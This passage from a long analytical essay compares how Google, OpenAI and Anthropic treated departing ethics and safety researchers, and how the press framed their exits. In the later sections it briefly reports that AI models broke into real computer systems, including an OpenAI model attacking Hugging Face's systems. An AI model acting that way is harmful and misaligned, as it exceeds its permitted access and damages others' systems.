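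Simonite could not establish who had decided to stop the paper, or why Google moved so fast when it could expect an outcry. Google did explain the secrecy about the objections, saying that managers feared Gebru would spread them around the company. That fear had a history. Soon after she arrived in 2018, Gebru complained on an internal list about "toxic men" and the lack of senior women, and Dean and a personnel representative called her in to discuss it. Later she and another woman warned Dean that a male researcher had faced an earlier accusation of sexual harassment. After Google fired the man, his lawyers accused the two women of defamation, and Google's own lawyers advised them to hire their own counsel. (Google told Bloomberg that it had investigated as soon as it received reports about him.)

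One researcher told Simonite that Gebru's behaviour was "very far outside the norm" and described a heated quarrel on a mailing list in the summer of 2020. It began when colleagues ignored her warning about racist and sexist output from a new text generator. Gebru agreed that the quarrel was heated but thought it had done some good. Her critics could take this history as evidence that she was a difficult colleague, while her supporters could conclude that managers had grown tired of her complaints. Either way, the paper was probably only part of the reason for her departure, and Gebru thought so too.

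### Jeff Dean's case against the paper

Dean defended the company in an email to Google's researchers, which he also published. He wrote that the paper fell short of Google's standard for published work because it left out a good deal of what other researchers had found. For example, he said it discussed the energy use and bias of large models without mentioning recent work on reducing either. He also complained that the team had asked for internal approval a day before the conference deadline, although Google required two weeks, and that someone had approved the paper without waiting for the reviewers' comments. The dispute was therefore over whether that approval was valid.

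Even if Dean was right about the missing citations, they don't explain what happened to Gebru. Researchers usually answer that kind of complaint by adding a paragraph, and she had asked for a chance to revise. The conference's reviewers later accepted the paper. Dean repeated his objection so often that, according to Simonite, some researchers joked about it.

Google employees offered two other explanations. One employee who knew the review process said that resistance grew as research came closer to search and advertising, the oldest and most powerful parts of the business. Others suspected a turf war between Gebru's group and colleagues who also worked on responsible AI but had closer ties to the product teams. In September 2020, 40 Google employees had met to discuss the future of language models, and nobody had invited Gebru's group. Neither explanation has much evidence beyond insiders'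 impressions, though the commercial one fits with product leaders being among those who objected.

### Apologies and a new manager

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, wrote to staff on 9 December 2020. He said he was sorry that Gebru's departure had led some employees to question their place at Google, and he promised to examine the circumstances. He did not say ending her employment had been wrong. Gebru replied on Twitter that he had apologised for how things had played out and not for what the company had done to her.

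The inquiry ended in February 2021, and Google did not publish its findings. In a memo to staff, Dean repeated Pichai's regret that some employees had come to doubt their place at the company. He went slightly further than Pichai by admitting that "we could have and should have handled this situation with more sensitivity", but he too apologized only for how Google had handled it. Gebru's former team had demanded her reinstatement in an email to Pichai, but neither man offered her job back or withdrew the criticism of the paper.

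That same week, Google put all its responsible AI teams under Marian Croak, who was to report to Dean. Kacholia would no longer oversee the ethics researchers, according to a Bloomberg report published in Fortune. Gebru's team had also asked for Kacholia to be reassigned, so this came close to what they wanted. Croak, who is Black, had chaired a meeting between Dean and Kacholia and a group of researchers and Black employees a few days after the dismissal. In a video announcing her new job, she described the field as full of conflict over whose definition of fairness or safety to use, and said she hoped for a "more diplomatic" conversation.

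Members of the Ethical AI team found the announcement undiplomatic. Alex Hanna wrote on Twitter that the team's advocacy had prompted the reorganisation and that they were the last to hear of it, despite promises to keep them informed. Engadget noted that Croak had no direct experience developing AI.

### Margaret Mitchell's dismissal

By then Google had locked Mitchell out of its computer systems for about a month. Mitchell had publicly blamed Gebru's dismissal on racism and sexism at Google and criticised Dean and Kacholia by name for not taking responsibility. She had also written a script to search her work email for evidence of discrimination. In January 2021 an automatic security rule locked her account. Google said the account had been used to copy thousands of files and share them with several external accounts.

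Google dismissed Mitchell on 19 February, which by her account was five weeks after the lockout. Kahn (2021), in *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group*, reported Google's explanation that its investigators had found violations of its code of conduct and security policies, including the removal of "confidential business-sensitive documents and private data of other employees". Mitchell's lawyers said Google had fired her for "raising concerns of race and gender equity", and her union had already raised the possibility of retaliation. On the day of the dismissal, Pichai emailed staff about new diversity measures, and the email included Dean's admission about Gebru.

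The two versions are partly compatible, since Mitchell may have broken the rule while collecting evidence of discrimination. She did not deny searching her email with a script, and messages about how managers had treated a colleague would almost certainly contain other employees' private data. Outsiders cannot check the more serious charge, about business-sensitive documents, because Google did not identify them. Nor can they tell whether Google would have dismissed an employee who had copied the same files for a harmless purpose.

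Grant and colleagues reported that the February reorganisation reduced Bengio's job by moving what was left of the Ethical AI team to Croak. No one had accused him of anything. He resigned on 6 April, after 14 years at Google, and went to Apple. His farewell email said he had learned how to lead researchers in a way that promotes "rigor, diversity and inclusion", which some colleagues may have taken as a comment on the dispute.

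### OpenAI closes its Superalignment team

OpenAI's leaders treated the people who resigned in 2024 graciously in public. In July 2023 the company had set up the Superalignment team, led by Jan Leike and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, to work out within four years how to control AI far more capable than people. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by that date, spread over the four years, but didn't specify an amount for any one year. Leike later said the team had struggled to obtain its share.

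Leike and Sutskever resigned in May 2024. Within days OpenAI closed their team and told Bloomberg that it was integrating the group more deeply into its other research. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, took charge of alignment research but left for Anthropic in August. Fortune reported from unnamed sources that the team had never received anything close to the fifth of computing power it was promised, and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Leike had publicly made the same complaint, so the shortage is hard to doubt. It is more arguable whether OpenAI had broken its promise, since less than a year of the four-year period had passed.

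Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied to Leike's thread the day it appeared, thanking him for his work on safety and writing that "he's right we have a lot more to do". The next day Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, signed a longer statement. They thanked Leike again, listed what OpenAI had done to prepare for AGI, and wrote that "there's no proven playbook for how to navigate the path to AGI". They promised careful testing and better security. They did not address Leike's complaint about computing power, which was the only part of his thread they could have refuted with a number.

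### OpenAI's exit agreements

On 17 May 2024, the day of Leike's thread, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which forbade them to criticise the company. The agreement had no time limit, and those who signed it also promised not to reveal that it existed. Anyone who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, which for many employees was most of their pay.

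Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign the agreement when he left in April because it would have stopped him from criticising OpenAI. He said the equity he was giving up made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth, and The New York Times later valued it at roughly $1.7 million. He made that choice before anyone outside the company knew about the terms. Other employees presumably signed to keep their equity. Because they had promised to keep the agreement secret, it is not known how many of them would otherwise have criticised the company.

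Altman responded a day after Piper's article. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, that the clause should not have been in any document, and that he had not known about it. Piper then reported on company documents from April 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI wide powers to cancel former employees' equity or stop them selling it. His signature weakened his claim to have been unaware, although a chief executive may well sign papers without reading every clause. The documents also showed that former employees had reason to fear being stopped from selling as well as losing their equity, because OpenAI was a private company and they could normally sell only in sales that it organised.

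On 23 May, six days after the first article, OpenAI told former employees that it was releasing them from the non-disparagement terms, except where the promise was mutual, and that it would not cancel vested equity. It also removed the clause from its standard exit papers. Kokotajlo kept his equity. When he went public with other critics in June, a spokeswoman defended OpenAI's safety record and welcomed debate, but did not attack him.

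Anthropic had also used non-disparagement clauses in some of its severance agreements, as co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged in July 2024. He wrote that Anthropic had never tied them to vested equity and was removing them because they conflicted with its mission. Anthropic's terms were milder than OpenAI's, but it too changed them only after the OpenAI scandal had drawn attention to the practice.

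### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal

OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024, a month before the scandal, for allegedly leaking information. That June, he said in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had written a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its most valuable secrets. By his account, he sent the memo to members of the board after a serious security incident, and HR gave him a formal warning.

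The alleged leak came to light later. Aschenbrenner said he had sent three outside researchers a brainstorming document about safety, after removing anything he thought sensitive, and that asking outsiders for comments was normal at OpenAI. When he asked what had been confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He also said OpenAI had told him the memo was why he was being fired rather than warned again.

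OpenAI denied this. A spokeswoman told The New York Times that the company appreciated his security concerns, that they had not led to his dismissal, and that it disagreed with many of his later claims about its work. Neither side disputes that he shared a document with outsiders. They disagree about whether OpenAI would have minded if he had not already annoyed its leaders. That question is also unresolved in Mitchell's case.

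### OpenAI's dismissals and its reply to Robinson in 2026

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI announced three more dismissals on similar grounds. It told CBS News that the employees had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). The company also said it had found a pattern of misconduct. The Wall Street Journal reported that all three were safety researchers and had allegedly given confidential material to an outside AI safety organisation. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* (Kanchwala, 2026) names them as Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni.

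There is little evidence to check the company's account against. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) says that the researchers' names came from anonymous sources, that OpenAI did not disclose what they had shared or with whom, and that early coverage carried no statement from any of them. They may have been trying to warn someone about a danger or may have been careless. Until one of them explains, they can't be placed in either the ethics group or the catastrophic-safety group.

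When David Robinson published his essay two days later, OpenAI's tone was quite different. A spokesperson told Reuters that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down" (*OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, 2026). OpenAI also said it kept strengthening its safety and security practices, The News International reported. It did not accuse Robinson of anything. Discrediting him would have been awkward, since he had helped draft its preparedness framework, the policy OpenAI uses to judge whether a model is too dangerous to release.

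The claim about pausing had some truth in it. Nolan had reported in September that both OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training while they investigated how their models had got into real computer systems. But OpenAI had also told journalists that on 28 August it began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. Robinson's main objection was to the trial and error that OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which a company can continue even if it pauses after every accident. He wanted precautions more like those in aviation or nuclear power, where engineers try to prevent accidents.

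### Anthropic's staff agree with Coxon

Anthropic's response to Jacob Coxon was unlike either of these. Two of its senior researchers publicly replied to Coxon and supported him. The company itself did not immediately answer a request for comment, and neither did OpenAI, according to Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

Evan Hubinger wrote that "Jacob is correct here". He used "we" for the belief that AI could kill everyone, and presented only the estimate of above 10 percent as his own. Stanciuc quotes the rest of his reply, in which he said he believed Anthropic was "trying its best" but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. Hubinger's own job is roughly to find such a plan. Samuel Marks began his thread by saying that he was speaking for himself, not Anthropic. He wrote that researchers have no reliable way to align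 AI systems, only methods that can "nudge" them towards better behaviour, citing the recent break-ins as evidence.

Neither man spoke for the company, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also agreed with most of what Coxon had written. On 12 September, a few days after Coxon's posts, Amodei called on AI companies to slow down, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) reported. The timing suggests a connection but doesn't prove one, because Amodei was also writing after the break-ins and after the July letter in which AI employees asked for tools to slow development. Before Coxon resigned, Anthropic had said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension".

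paddo is sceptical about all this agreement. Amodei accepted the warning and then published a plan to keep building, from which paddo concludes that Coxon and Anthropic never disagreed about the facts. That seems right, and it explains why agreeing cost Anthropic so little. Dean had to argue that the Stochastic Parrots paper was poor, because accepting its criticisms would have embarrassed a company that was putting language models into its search engine. Amodei could accept most of what Coxon said because Anthropic's case for existing begins from the same danger. The remaining disagreement was about whether anyone should keep working there, and by staying Hubinger had already answered that.

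### What explains the different treatment

The table compares the main cases and adds two resignations from Google that drew a response from the company. When Hinton left in 2023, Dean thanked him for a decade of work and said that Google remained committed to a responsible approach to AI. When Alex Hanna and Dylan Baker left in 2022, a spokesperson thanked them for their contributions.

| Name | Employer and year | Main concern | Exit | What the company or its leaders said |
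|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gebru | Google, 2020 | present harms | dismissal | paper below standard; conduct unsuited to a manager |
| Mitchell | Google, 2021 | present harms | dismissal | broke conduct and security rules |
| Hanna and Dylan Baker | Google, 2022 | present harms | resignation | thanks |
| Hinton | Google, 2023 | catastrophic risk | resignation | thanks and praise |
| Aschenbrenner | OpenAI, 2024 | catastrophic risk | dismissal | leaked information |
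| Leike | OpenAI, 2024 | catastrophic risk | resignation | thanks; partial agreement |
| Kokotajlo | OpenAI, 2024 | catastrophic risk | resignation | general defence of its safety record |
| Coxon | Anthropic, 2026 | catastrophic risk | resignation | substantial agreement |
| Robinson | OpenAI, 2026 | catastrophic risk | resignation | general defence of its safety record |

How someone left predicts the company's public tone better than what they were worried about. The companies accused all three people they dismissed of misconduct, and none of those who resigned, whether the concern was ethics or catastrophic safety. Hanna resigned over ethics and still received thanks after a scathing farewell letter. Aschenbrenner, who feared catastrophe, was dismissed and accused of misconduct.

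This explanation is partly circular, though. A company that fires someone needs a reason that will stand up in court, and a company that has lost someone anyway has little to gain from an insult. It also leaves open why these three lost their jobs while the others chose when to leave. Gebru, Mitchell and Aschenbrenner had all challenged particular managers from inside, over something those managers could have changed. Gebru set conditions, Mitchell collected evidence, and Aschenbrenner bypassed his managers and went to the board. Coxon and Robinson made their criticism public after they had resigned. Leike is a partial exception because he had argued with OpenAI's leaders for some time before he left, but he ran the team in question and had less need to bypass anyone.

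Hubinger and Marks criticised the industry while they still worked in it, which might make them seem stronger exceptions, but they asked no manager at Anthropic to reverse a decision and revealed no documents. Their posts are better evidence that Anthropic tolerates gloomy opinions than that it would tolerate what Gebru did.

Mitchell's and Aschenbrenner's dismissals are the most alike. Both had recently made serious accusations against their employers, both handled internal material in a way that gave the company a security reason to act, and both called that reason a pretext. Their employers treated them much the same, although the two differed in concern, employer, year and sex. Gebru's dismissal differed from both, as nobody accused her of taking or leaking anything. Kacholia cited Gebru's email to colleagues about discrimination at work, so Google openly penalised her for what she had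 written. Google also acted within about a day, whereas it investigated Mitchell for five weeks first.

Gebru's harsher treatment may have been partly due to her subject, or to her being a Black woman who had complained about racism and sexism. The comparison can't rule this out. No company in the table dismissed a catastrophic-safety critic for a rude email, but none of those critics is known to have sent one while negotiating with a manager. Google never dismissed anyone in the table over catastrophic risk, and Anthropic has not had a prominent ethics departure, so it is unclear how either company would have handled such a case.

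Among people who resigned, differences in treatment depended mostly on the employer. OpenAI's exit agreements put Kokotajlo's savings at risk regardless of what he planned to say, and they would have applied equally to a colleague who left over discrimination. Amodei agreed with Coxon, which fits how Anthropic describes itself. Google had no reason to express similar agreement with Gebru, and OpenAI agreed only partly with Leike.

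The year also mattered, though less clearly. By 2026 OpenAI had gone two years without its non-disparagement clause, and both it and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, so a fight with a popular critic would have been expensive. But OpenAI was still willing to fire people who worked on safety, as it did when it dismissed the three researchers that same autumn.

### What the companies changed

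Google made the most changes, but few of them gave Gebru what she had asked for. It tied part of senior executives' pay to diversity goals, hired more staff to work on employee retention, and wrote new procedures for potentially contentious exits. These changes addressed her complaint that leaders faced no consequences for hiring so few women. She had also asked for a more transparent review of research. Google promised to streamline the process, but a source at the company told Simonite that papers on sensitive or commercial subjects would need more input from lawyers and product teams.

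Google researcher Nicholas Carlini, who worked on another paper about language models, complained in a long internal email that company lawyers had played down the problems the paper reported and removed references to Google's technology. He compared this to "Big Brother stepping in". Mitchell had tried to save the Stochastic Parrots paper by telling executives that publishing it would help show that Google could police itself. Dean admitted in May 2021 that the company's reputation had suffered among people interested in AI ethics. That month Google announced that language models would play a larger part in its search engine and voice assistant.

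Anthropic has announced no change that it attributes to Coxon. OpenAI responded to the turmoil of 2024 partly by forming new committees. In late May, eleven days after Leike's thread, its board formed a safety and security committee that included Altman. He left in September, when the board made the committee an independent body with the power to delay a release. But OpenAI did not rebuild the Superalignment team. That October, as Miles Brundage left, it also disbanded the group that advised it on readiness for AGI.

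OpenAI's reversal on exit agreements was the quickest and most complete concession any of these companies made. A journalist had obtained the documents, so nobody had to rely on a former employee's account of them, and the company could fix the problem without delaying a product.

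## How the press told the stories

Few people saw the emails, contracts and memos behind these disputes, so most learned about them from news reports. Reporters have to choose which facts, people and causes to put first, which media researchers call framing. Early reports on Gebru and Mitchell usually described a workplace dispute over race and censorship, while reports on Hinton and Coxon usually described a warning from someone who knew the technology from the inside. Coverage of Leike's resignation included both kinds of description.

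### Gebru's dismissal as a workplace story

Headlines collected by Google News give an idea of how the press covered Gebru's departure from Google in December 2020. TechCrunch reported that the co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team "says she was fired for sending an email". The Wall Street Journal gave two causes, a dispute over her work and an "impolitic email", while Reuters focused on whether Google had fired her. NBC News wrote about Google workers mobilising against the firing of a "top Black female executive", although Gebru was a researcher who co-led a small team. NPR also mentioned her race in its headline, in a report that ran as *Ousted Black Google Researcher* on Alabama Public Radio. The Columbia Journalism Review referred to both race and censorship in its headline, *Google silences and then fires a Black artificial-intelligence expert* (2020).

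Journalists had practical reasons to lead with diversity. The paper was still unpublished, whereas Gebru's email and Dean's answer were online almost at once. Diversity was also one of Gebru's own complaints. Her email attacked Google's commitment to it as well as the company's handling of the paper, and she had tweeted that Google pushed her out because of the email, as Kahn (2020) reported in *Google ethics researcher's departure renews worries the company is silencing whistleblowers*.

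Several outlets led with the paper. The New York Times' headline was "Google Researcher Says She Was Fired Over Paper Highlighting Bias in A.I.", where "highlighting" implies that the bias is real. In an Associated Press report, which The Public's Radio ran as *Google AI researcher's exit sparks ethics, bias concerns*, Matt O'Brien blamed the exit on a dispute over a paper on the "societal dangers of an emerging branch of AI". He explained what the paper was about and raised the possibility that "showy efforts at ethical AI" are of little use once their conclusions threaten profits.

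MIT Technology Review covered the story most thoroughly. Karen Hao's article for the magazine, "We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google", summarized the paper's argument for people who could not yet read it. The magazine then published a long interview with Gebru (MIT Technology Review, 2020). By February 2021, *Timnit Gebru's ouster shows how Big Tech dominates AI ethics* (Schwab, 2021) described the biases and carbon emissions of large language models in its second paragraph.

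### The pioneer and the insiders

On 2 May 2023 The New York Times ran a front-page story about Hinton headed "He Warns of Risks of AI He Helped Create", according to Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023). Fortune (2023) introduced him as the "godfather of artificial intelligence", who was having second thoughts about "the fruits of his labors". Both descriptions base his authority on his having helped build the technology he now feared. Someone who turns against his own work makes a better story than a critic whose job was to find faults, and many readers will also find him more convincing.

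The Christian Science Monitor's *Heed the warning signs?* described alarm about AI as a "popular pastime" among public figures from Elon Musk to Henry Kissinger, but noted that insiders' concerns were attracting particular attention.

Coxon was unknown, so reporters identified him by his employer. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) is typical, and The Philadelphia Inquirer likewise opened with his employer and "existential risks to humanity". Axios called him a whistleblower, which is a loose use of the word, because he had been at Anthropic for only four months and told Axios he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors. Kahn's 2020 headline had also put Gebru among the whistleblowers, so the press has used the label for both groups.

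Emily Forlini complained in Fortune that Coxon had left the public anxious without telling anyone what to do about it. This was a little unfair, since he had raised the possibility of a temporary ban on making models more capable.

Leike fits the insider pattern less well than Hinton or Coxon. Goldman and Kahn's Fortune headline was about OpenAI's preference for "shiny products", a complaint about an employer's priorities. He also resigned six months after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and then took him back. Lichtenberg (2026) writes in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that coverage of that episode read like an internal corporate story to much of the public. So reporters sometimes treated catastrophic-safety departures as office disputes too.

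### Four reports side by side

Fortune reported on Gebru, Mitchell and Coxon, so their coverage can be compared within one outlet. Kahn wrote both of the earlier Fortune reports, and Fortune updated the one on Gebru after publication to add Dean's email and Gebru's comments to Bloomberg. A report from The Intercept, an investigative news site, adds Liguori, Coxon's closest match in the ethics group. With only four hand-picked articles, this comparison can illustrate a difference in framing but not measure it.

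| Person and report | Headline verb | Description of the person | Who suffers | Whose reply appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gebru: Kahn, December 2020 | "renews" (worries), with the noun "departure" | "prominent A.I. researcher", known for promoting diversity | Gebru and other employees who dissent; late in the article, groups that biased software misrepresents | Jeff Dean, from his email to staff |
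| Mitchell: Kahn, February 2021 | "fires" | a researcher who specialised in AI ethics and led Google's team | Mitchell, Gebru and Black employees | Google, in a statement accusing Mitchell of misconduct |
| Coxon: Nolan, September 2026 | "resigns", "warning" | "Anthropic engineer" with three years in model training | everyone | two Anthropic colleagues, who agree with him |
| Liguori: Biddle, October 2026 | "resigns" | research engineer at DeepMind | people whom the US and Israeli militaries may kill | nobody, in the introduction to the interview |

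The wording of the headlines depended on how each person left. Google is the subject of the headline about Mitchell, while Coxon and Liguori are the subjects of theirs, although one left over extinction and the other over war. The headline about Gebru uses "departure", which leaves open who ended her employment and which both she and Google could accept. Kahn's first sentence was just as careful, reporting that Gebru had left, "saying she was fired".

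The reports differ more in how soon a reader learns what the technology might do. Kahn mentioned the disputed paper in his fourth paragraph but did not explain language models, or why they can be biased, until the nineteenth of 21. He then accepted Gebru's technical point, stating as fact that such software "has been shown to incorporate gender and racial bias", but he used it as background. Nolan's headline and first sentence both contained the phrase "gambling with our lives", in which "our" includes the reader.

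The replies also leave different impressions. Kahn quoted two of Gebru's supporters and then gave Dean two paragraphs to criticise her paper, so readers saw a dispute. Kahn also presented Mitchell's departure as a dispute, printing Google's accusations next to a union's suspicion of retaliation. Nolan's readers saw Hubinger and Marks confirm what Coxon had written, mainly because Anthropic's staff agreed with him. But Nolan quoted no one who thinks extinction unlikely, though such people were easy to find.

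Biddle was the only one of the three reporters to contrast the two groups. According to the line under his headline, Liguori left over current contracts, "not speculative fears of an AI apocalypse", and in his opening paragraph he set her apart from a "wave" of researchers who had quit over such fears. Even in a sympathetic report on an ethics departure, he used the catastrophic-safety departures as the point of reference, which would have made no sense in 2020.

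### Studies of AI news

The studies discussed here analysed much larger samples of AI news. None examined reports on departures, but they can show what other AI coverage was like.

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) provide the figures closest to the subject in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to search 42,853 English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024 for descriptions of harm from AI. They found 16,312 such articles from 27 countries, each of which could mention several kinds of harm. About a quarter covered economic risks such as lost jobs. Discrimination and bias appeared in 13.0 percent, nearly twice the 7.24 percent that covered existential risks. Environmental risks, including the energy use that opens the argument of the Stochastic Parrots paper, appeared in only 1.86 percent.

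These percentages are approximate. The researchers compared GPT-4o's labels with their own for 1,060 harms and found that it had put about 15 percent in a plainly wrong category.

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a second study by the same three researchers, covered 12,385 articles from six countries and looked more closely at the politics of American outlets. It found that 36.1 percent of articles from right-leaning outlets covered discrimination or toxic content, compared with 24.9 percent from left-leaning ones, though the right-leaning outlets often meant discrimination against conservatives. On AI safety, right-leaning outlets tended to write about extinction or loss of control, while left-leaning outlets tended to write about chatbots whose safeguards break easily. Counting articles about "bias" or "safety" is therefore a poor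 way to tell whose argument they support.

Coverage also changed over time. *Ever heard of ethical AI?* (2022) reviewed earlier research and called ethics a "niche topic" in news about AI. One study it cites found that German articles describing AI's opportunities were more than twice as common as articles on its risks. Gebru's dismissal was a rare case of AI ethics becoming major news. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) found that the share of AI articles using the language of danger, including weapons, crime and deception, rose from 37.7 to 44.8 percent after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

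More talk of danger did not necessarily help the ethics camp. *Mapping ChatGPT in Mainstream Media to Unravel Jobs and Diversity Challenges* (2023) counted words in 10,902 headlines from the months after ChatGPT's release. Jobs, diversity, ethics, copyright and gender together made up about 6 percent, while large technology companies dominated. Counting words in short headlines is a crude measure, but the result suggests that an article could discuss discrimination without its editor considering the topic worth a headline.

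American reporters also write negatively about other subjects. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, studied 8,924 articles about AI from 12 news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. They estimated that 33.1 percent of the North American articles were negative, compared with at most 14.7 percent elsewhere. But 40.8 percent of North American articles on other subjects were negative too. North American articles about AI were also 15.1 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary message, but the gap shrank to 5.0 points after Piper and Pearman adjusted for the general negativity of North American news. An alarming headline about Coxon may therefore partly reflect how American newsrooms cover the news in general.

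Few large-scale studies have yet examined how people talk about AI, according to *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026). One study it describes sorted AI news into four narratives, including existential risk and immediate societal risks. That scheme would suit a study of departures quite well, but such a study would need newer articles, because none of the samples here extends past October 2024, almost two years before Coxon resigned.

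### Why Coxon's post spread

Axios reported that Coxon's post had more than 115 million views on 9 September 2026, and Forlini reported over 150 million the next afternoon. Leike's post about "shiny products" had drawn 6.1 million. Sharma's resignation reached about 1 million views in its first 48 hours, according to Lichtenberg. A view on X means only that a post appeared on a screen, and one person can account for several, so the "100 million people" in some reports were probably fewer. Still, Coxon's post had about 25 times as many views as Leike's, a difference too large to dismiss. Gebru's 2020 tweets predate public view counts, so they can't be compared.

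Two days after the post, Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, tried to explain the difference in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (Lambert, 2026). He compared earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground, because they held the attention of people already interested in AI risk for a while and then faded. During 2026, people outside the industry began to think they ought to pay attention, after an OpenAI model attacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, and OpenAI announced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Coxon then offered them a story of fear, which Lambert considers the simplest kind to tell and the hardest to ignore.

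Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with The Wall Street Journal before he posted, and Lambert suspects that he also asked AI safety groups to share the post. Daniel Kokotajlo's appearance on Joe Rogan's podcast came out the same day. Lambert concedes that this looks like a coordinated campaign, but he thinks Coxon and his allies simply took an opportunity, because nobody involved expected to reach so many people. Gebru had no chance to prepare. She announced her dismissal on Twitter close to midnight, after Google had cut off her account.

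Lambert's account is more credible because he does not share Coxon's fear. He thinks extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing, although he takes cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and biological risks seriously.

Lichtenberg also thought the audience had changed, but he emphasised data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI. Polls showed most Americans turning against them in February and March 2026, just as Sharma resigned. By September, 64 percent of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey said that building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77 percent worried about electricity prices. When Hinton left in 2023, data centres were not yet a political issue. This explanation is plausible but rests mostly on timing, and people can be angry about electricity bills without believing that AI will kill everyone.

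Lichtenberg's other suggestion was an "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a belief that seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can start by accident, for example when a few large accounts share a post early, and it can spread a true claim as easily as a false one. If that happened, the view count is no evidence that Coxon was more likely to be right than Sharma.

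Both explanations may underrate what Coxon wrote. Coxon said that AI could soon kill everyone, which neither Leike nor Sharma had written, although Lichtenberg called Leike's post "nearly identical". Hubinger then confirmed the claim and gave reporters a number to print. No earlier resignation had given the press a claim this short that a senior colleague at the same company also vouched for.

### Whether the press credited Hinton with the women's warnings

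Front-page coverage of Hinton in 2023 annoyed people who remembered Gebru. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging company Signal and a former Google employee, tweeted that women were the ones "who rang the AI alarm years ago". She named Gebru, Mitchell and herself, and said their employers had retaliated against them for it. Thalen collected similar complaints in *Google's ex-AI chief praised for speaking out*, including one from a user who thought Hinton's concerns were "the very same" as those of Gebru's team. That August, the Rolling Stone article made the argument at length and raised the question of how the risk might have changed if people had listened to Gebru.

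The New York Times, The Wall Street Journal, Reuters, the Associated Press and NPR all covered Gebru's dismissal in 2020. The New York Times mentioned bias in its headline, and MIT Technology Review published a guide to the paper within days. Fortune (2020) followed its first report with another on the damage to Google's reputation, quoting Joy Buolamwini, Gebru's co-author on the facial recognition study. After the dismissals, The New York Times' *Who Is Making Sure the A.I. Machines Aren't Racist* recounted Gebru and Mitchell's work and reported that people had hailed it as groundbreaking.

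Reporters still mentioned Gebru and Mitchell when Hinton left. In *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings*, published the day after Hinton's departure made the front page, O'Brien (2023) mentioned Gebru's ouster and quoted Mitchell, who was upset that Hinton had not spoken out while he held power at Google. O'Brien had also covered Gebru's dismissal.

Hinton's warnings differed from the women's, so it is also wrong to say that he repeated them. He shared their worry about misinformation, but his main fear was that machines would take control, which the Stochastic Parrots paper does not predict. He drew the distinction himself on CNN, saying that Gebru's ideas "aren't as existentially serious". In the same article, he explained his silence in 2020 by saying that he had never dealt with Gebru at Google and that colleagues he trusted disagreed about her firing.

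In May 2023, the press used Hinton's resignation as an occasion to report his opinion of AI. In December 2020, coverage of Gebru usually focused on her dismissal and treated her opinion of AI as one possible cause. A reader could follow her story for days and remember that Google had treated a Black researcher badly without learning what a language model was. Prejudice does not fully explain the difference, because ChatGPT did not exist in 2020 and a disputed firing is newsworthy in itself. But the press could not have presented Gebru as a pioneer of AI, however good her argument. That required decades of prominence in the field, and Gebru told Rolling Stone that when she entered it, she would see four or five Black people at conferences of five thousand or more.

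## Who supported the people who left

Before Google dismissed her, Gebru had co-founded Black in AI, a group that supports Black AI researchers. It was one of several organisations that publicly supported her. The people who left OpenAI and Anthropic over catastrophic risk also had help, but mostly from different organisations, donors and lawyers.

### The open letter for Gebru

Google employees published an open letter within a day of Gebru's dismissal. They called it "an act of retaliation" that "heralds danger for people working for ethical and just AI" (NPR, 2020). They wanted senior managers to meet the Ethical AI team and explain why they had rejected the Stochastic Parrots paper. According to *Google's targeted firing of Timnit Gebru*, in the newsletter alphabetworkers, the organisers ran an online account that dated from the 2018 walkout, when thousands of Google employees protested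 against the company's handling of sexual harassment.

Signatures in support of Timnit Gebru came quickly. An early count by TechTarget had 591 Google employees and 823 outsiders. Computing's *Google employees express anger over 'sacking' of Timnit Gebru* gave 2,060 and 2,658, and on 10 December People of Color in Tech (2020) gave 2,278 and 3,114. Google employees made up about 42 percent of the signatories in both the first and last counts. The 2,278 employees were under 2 percent of the roughly 135,000 people who worked for Alphabet, Google's parent company, but they were openly criticising their own employer. Researchers at DeepMind, which Alphabet also owned, signed too, according to Silicon UK's *Support Grows For ‘Fired’ Google AI Expert*.

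On 16 December, the Ethical AI team sent Pichai its own demands, which went beyond Gebru's reinstatement. Fortune (2020) reported that the team wanted a more senior job for her and apologies from Dean and Kacholia. The team also asked for freedom to do research that contested Google's "short-term interests and immediate revenue agendas".

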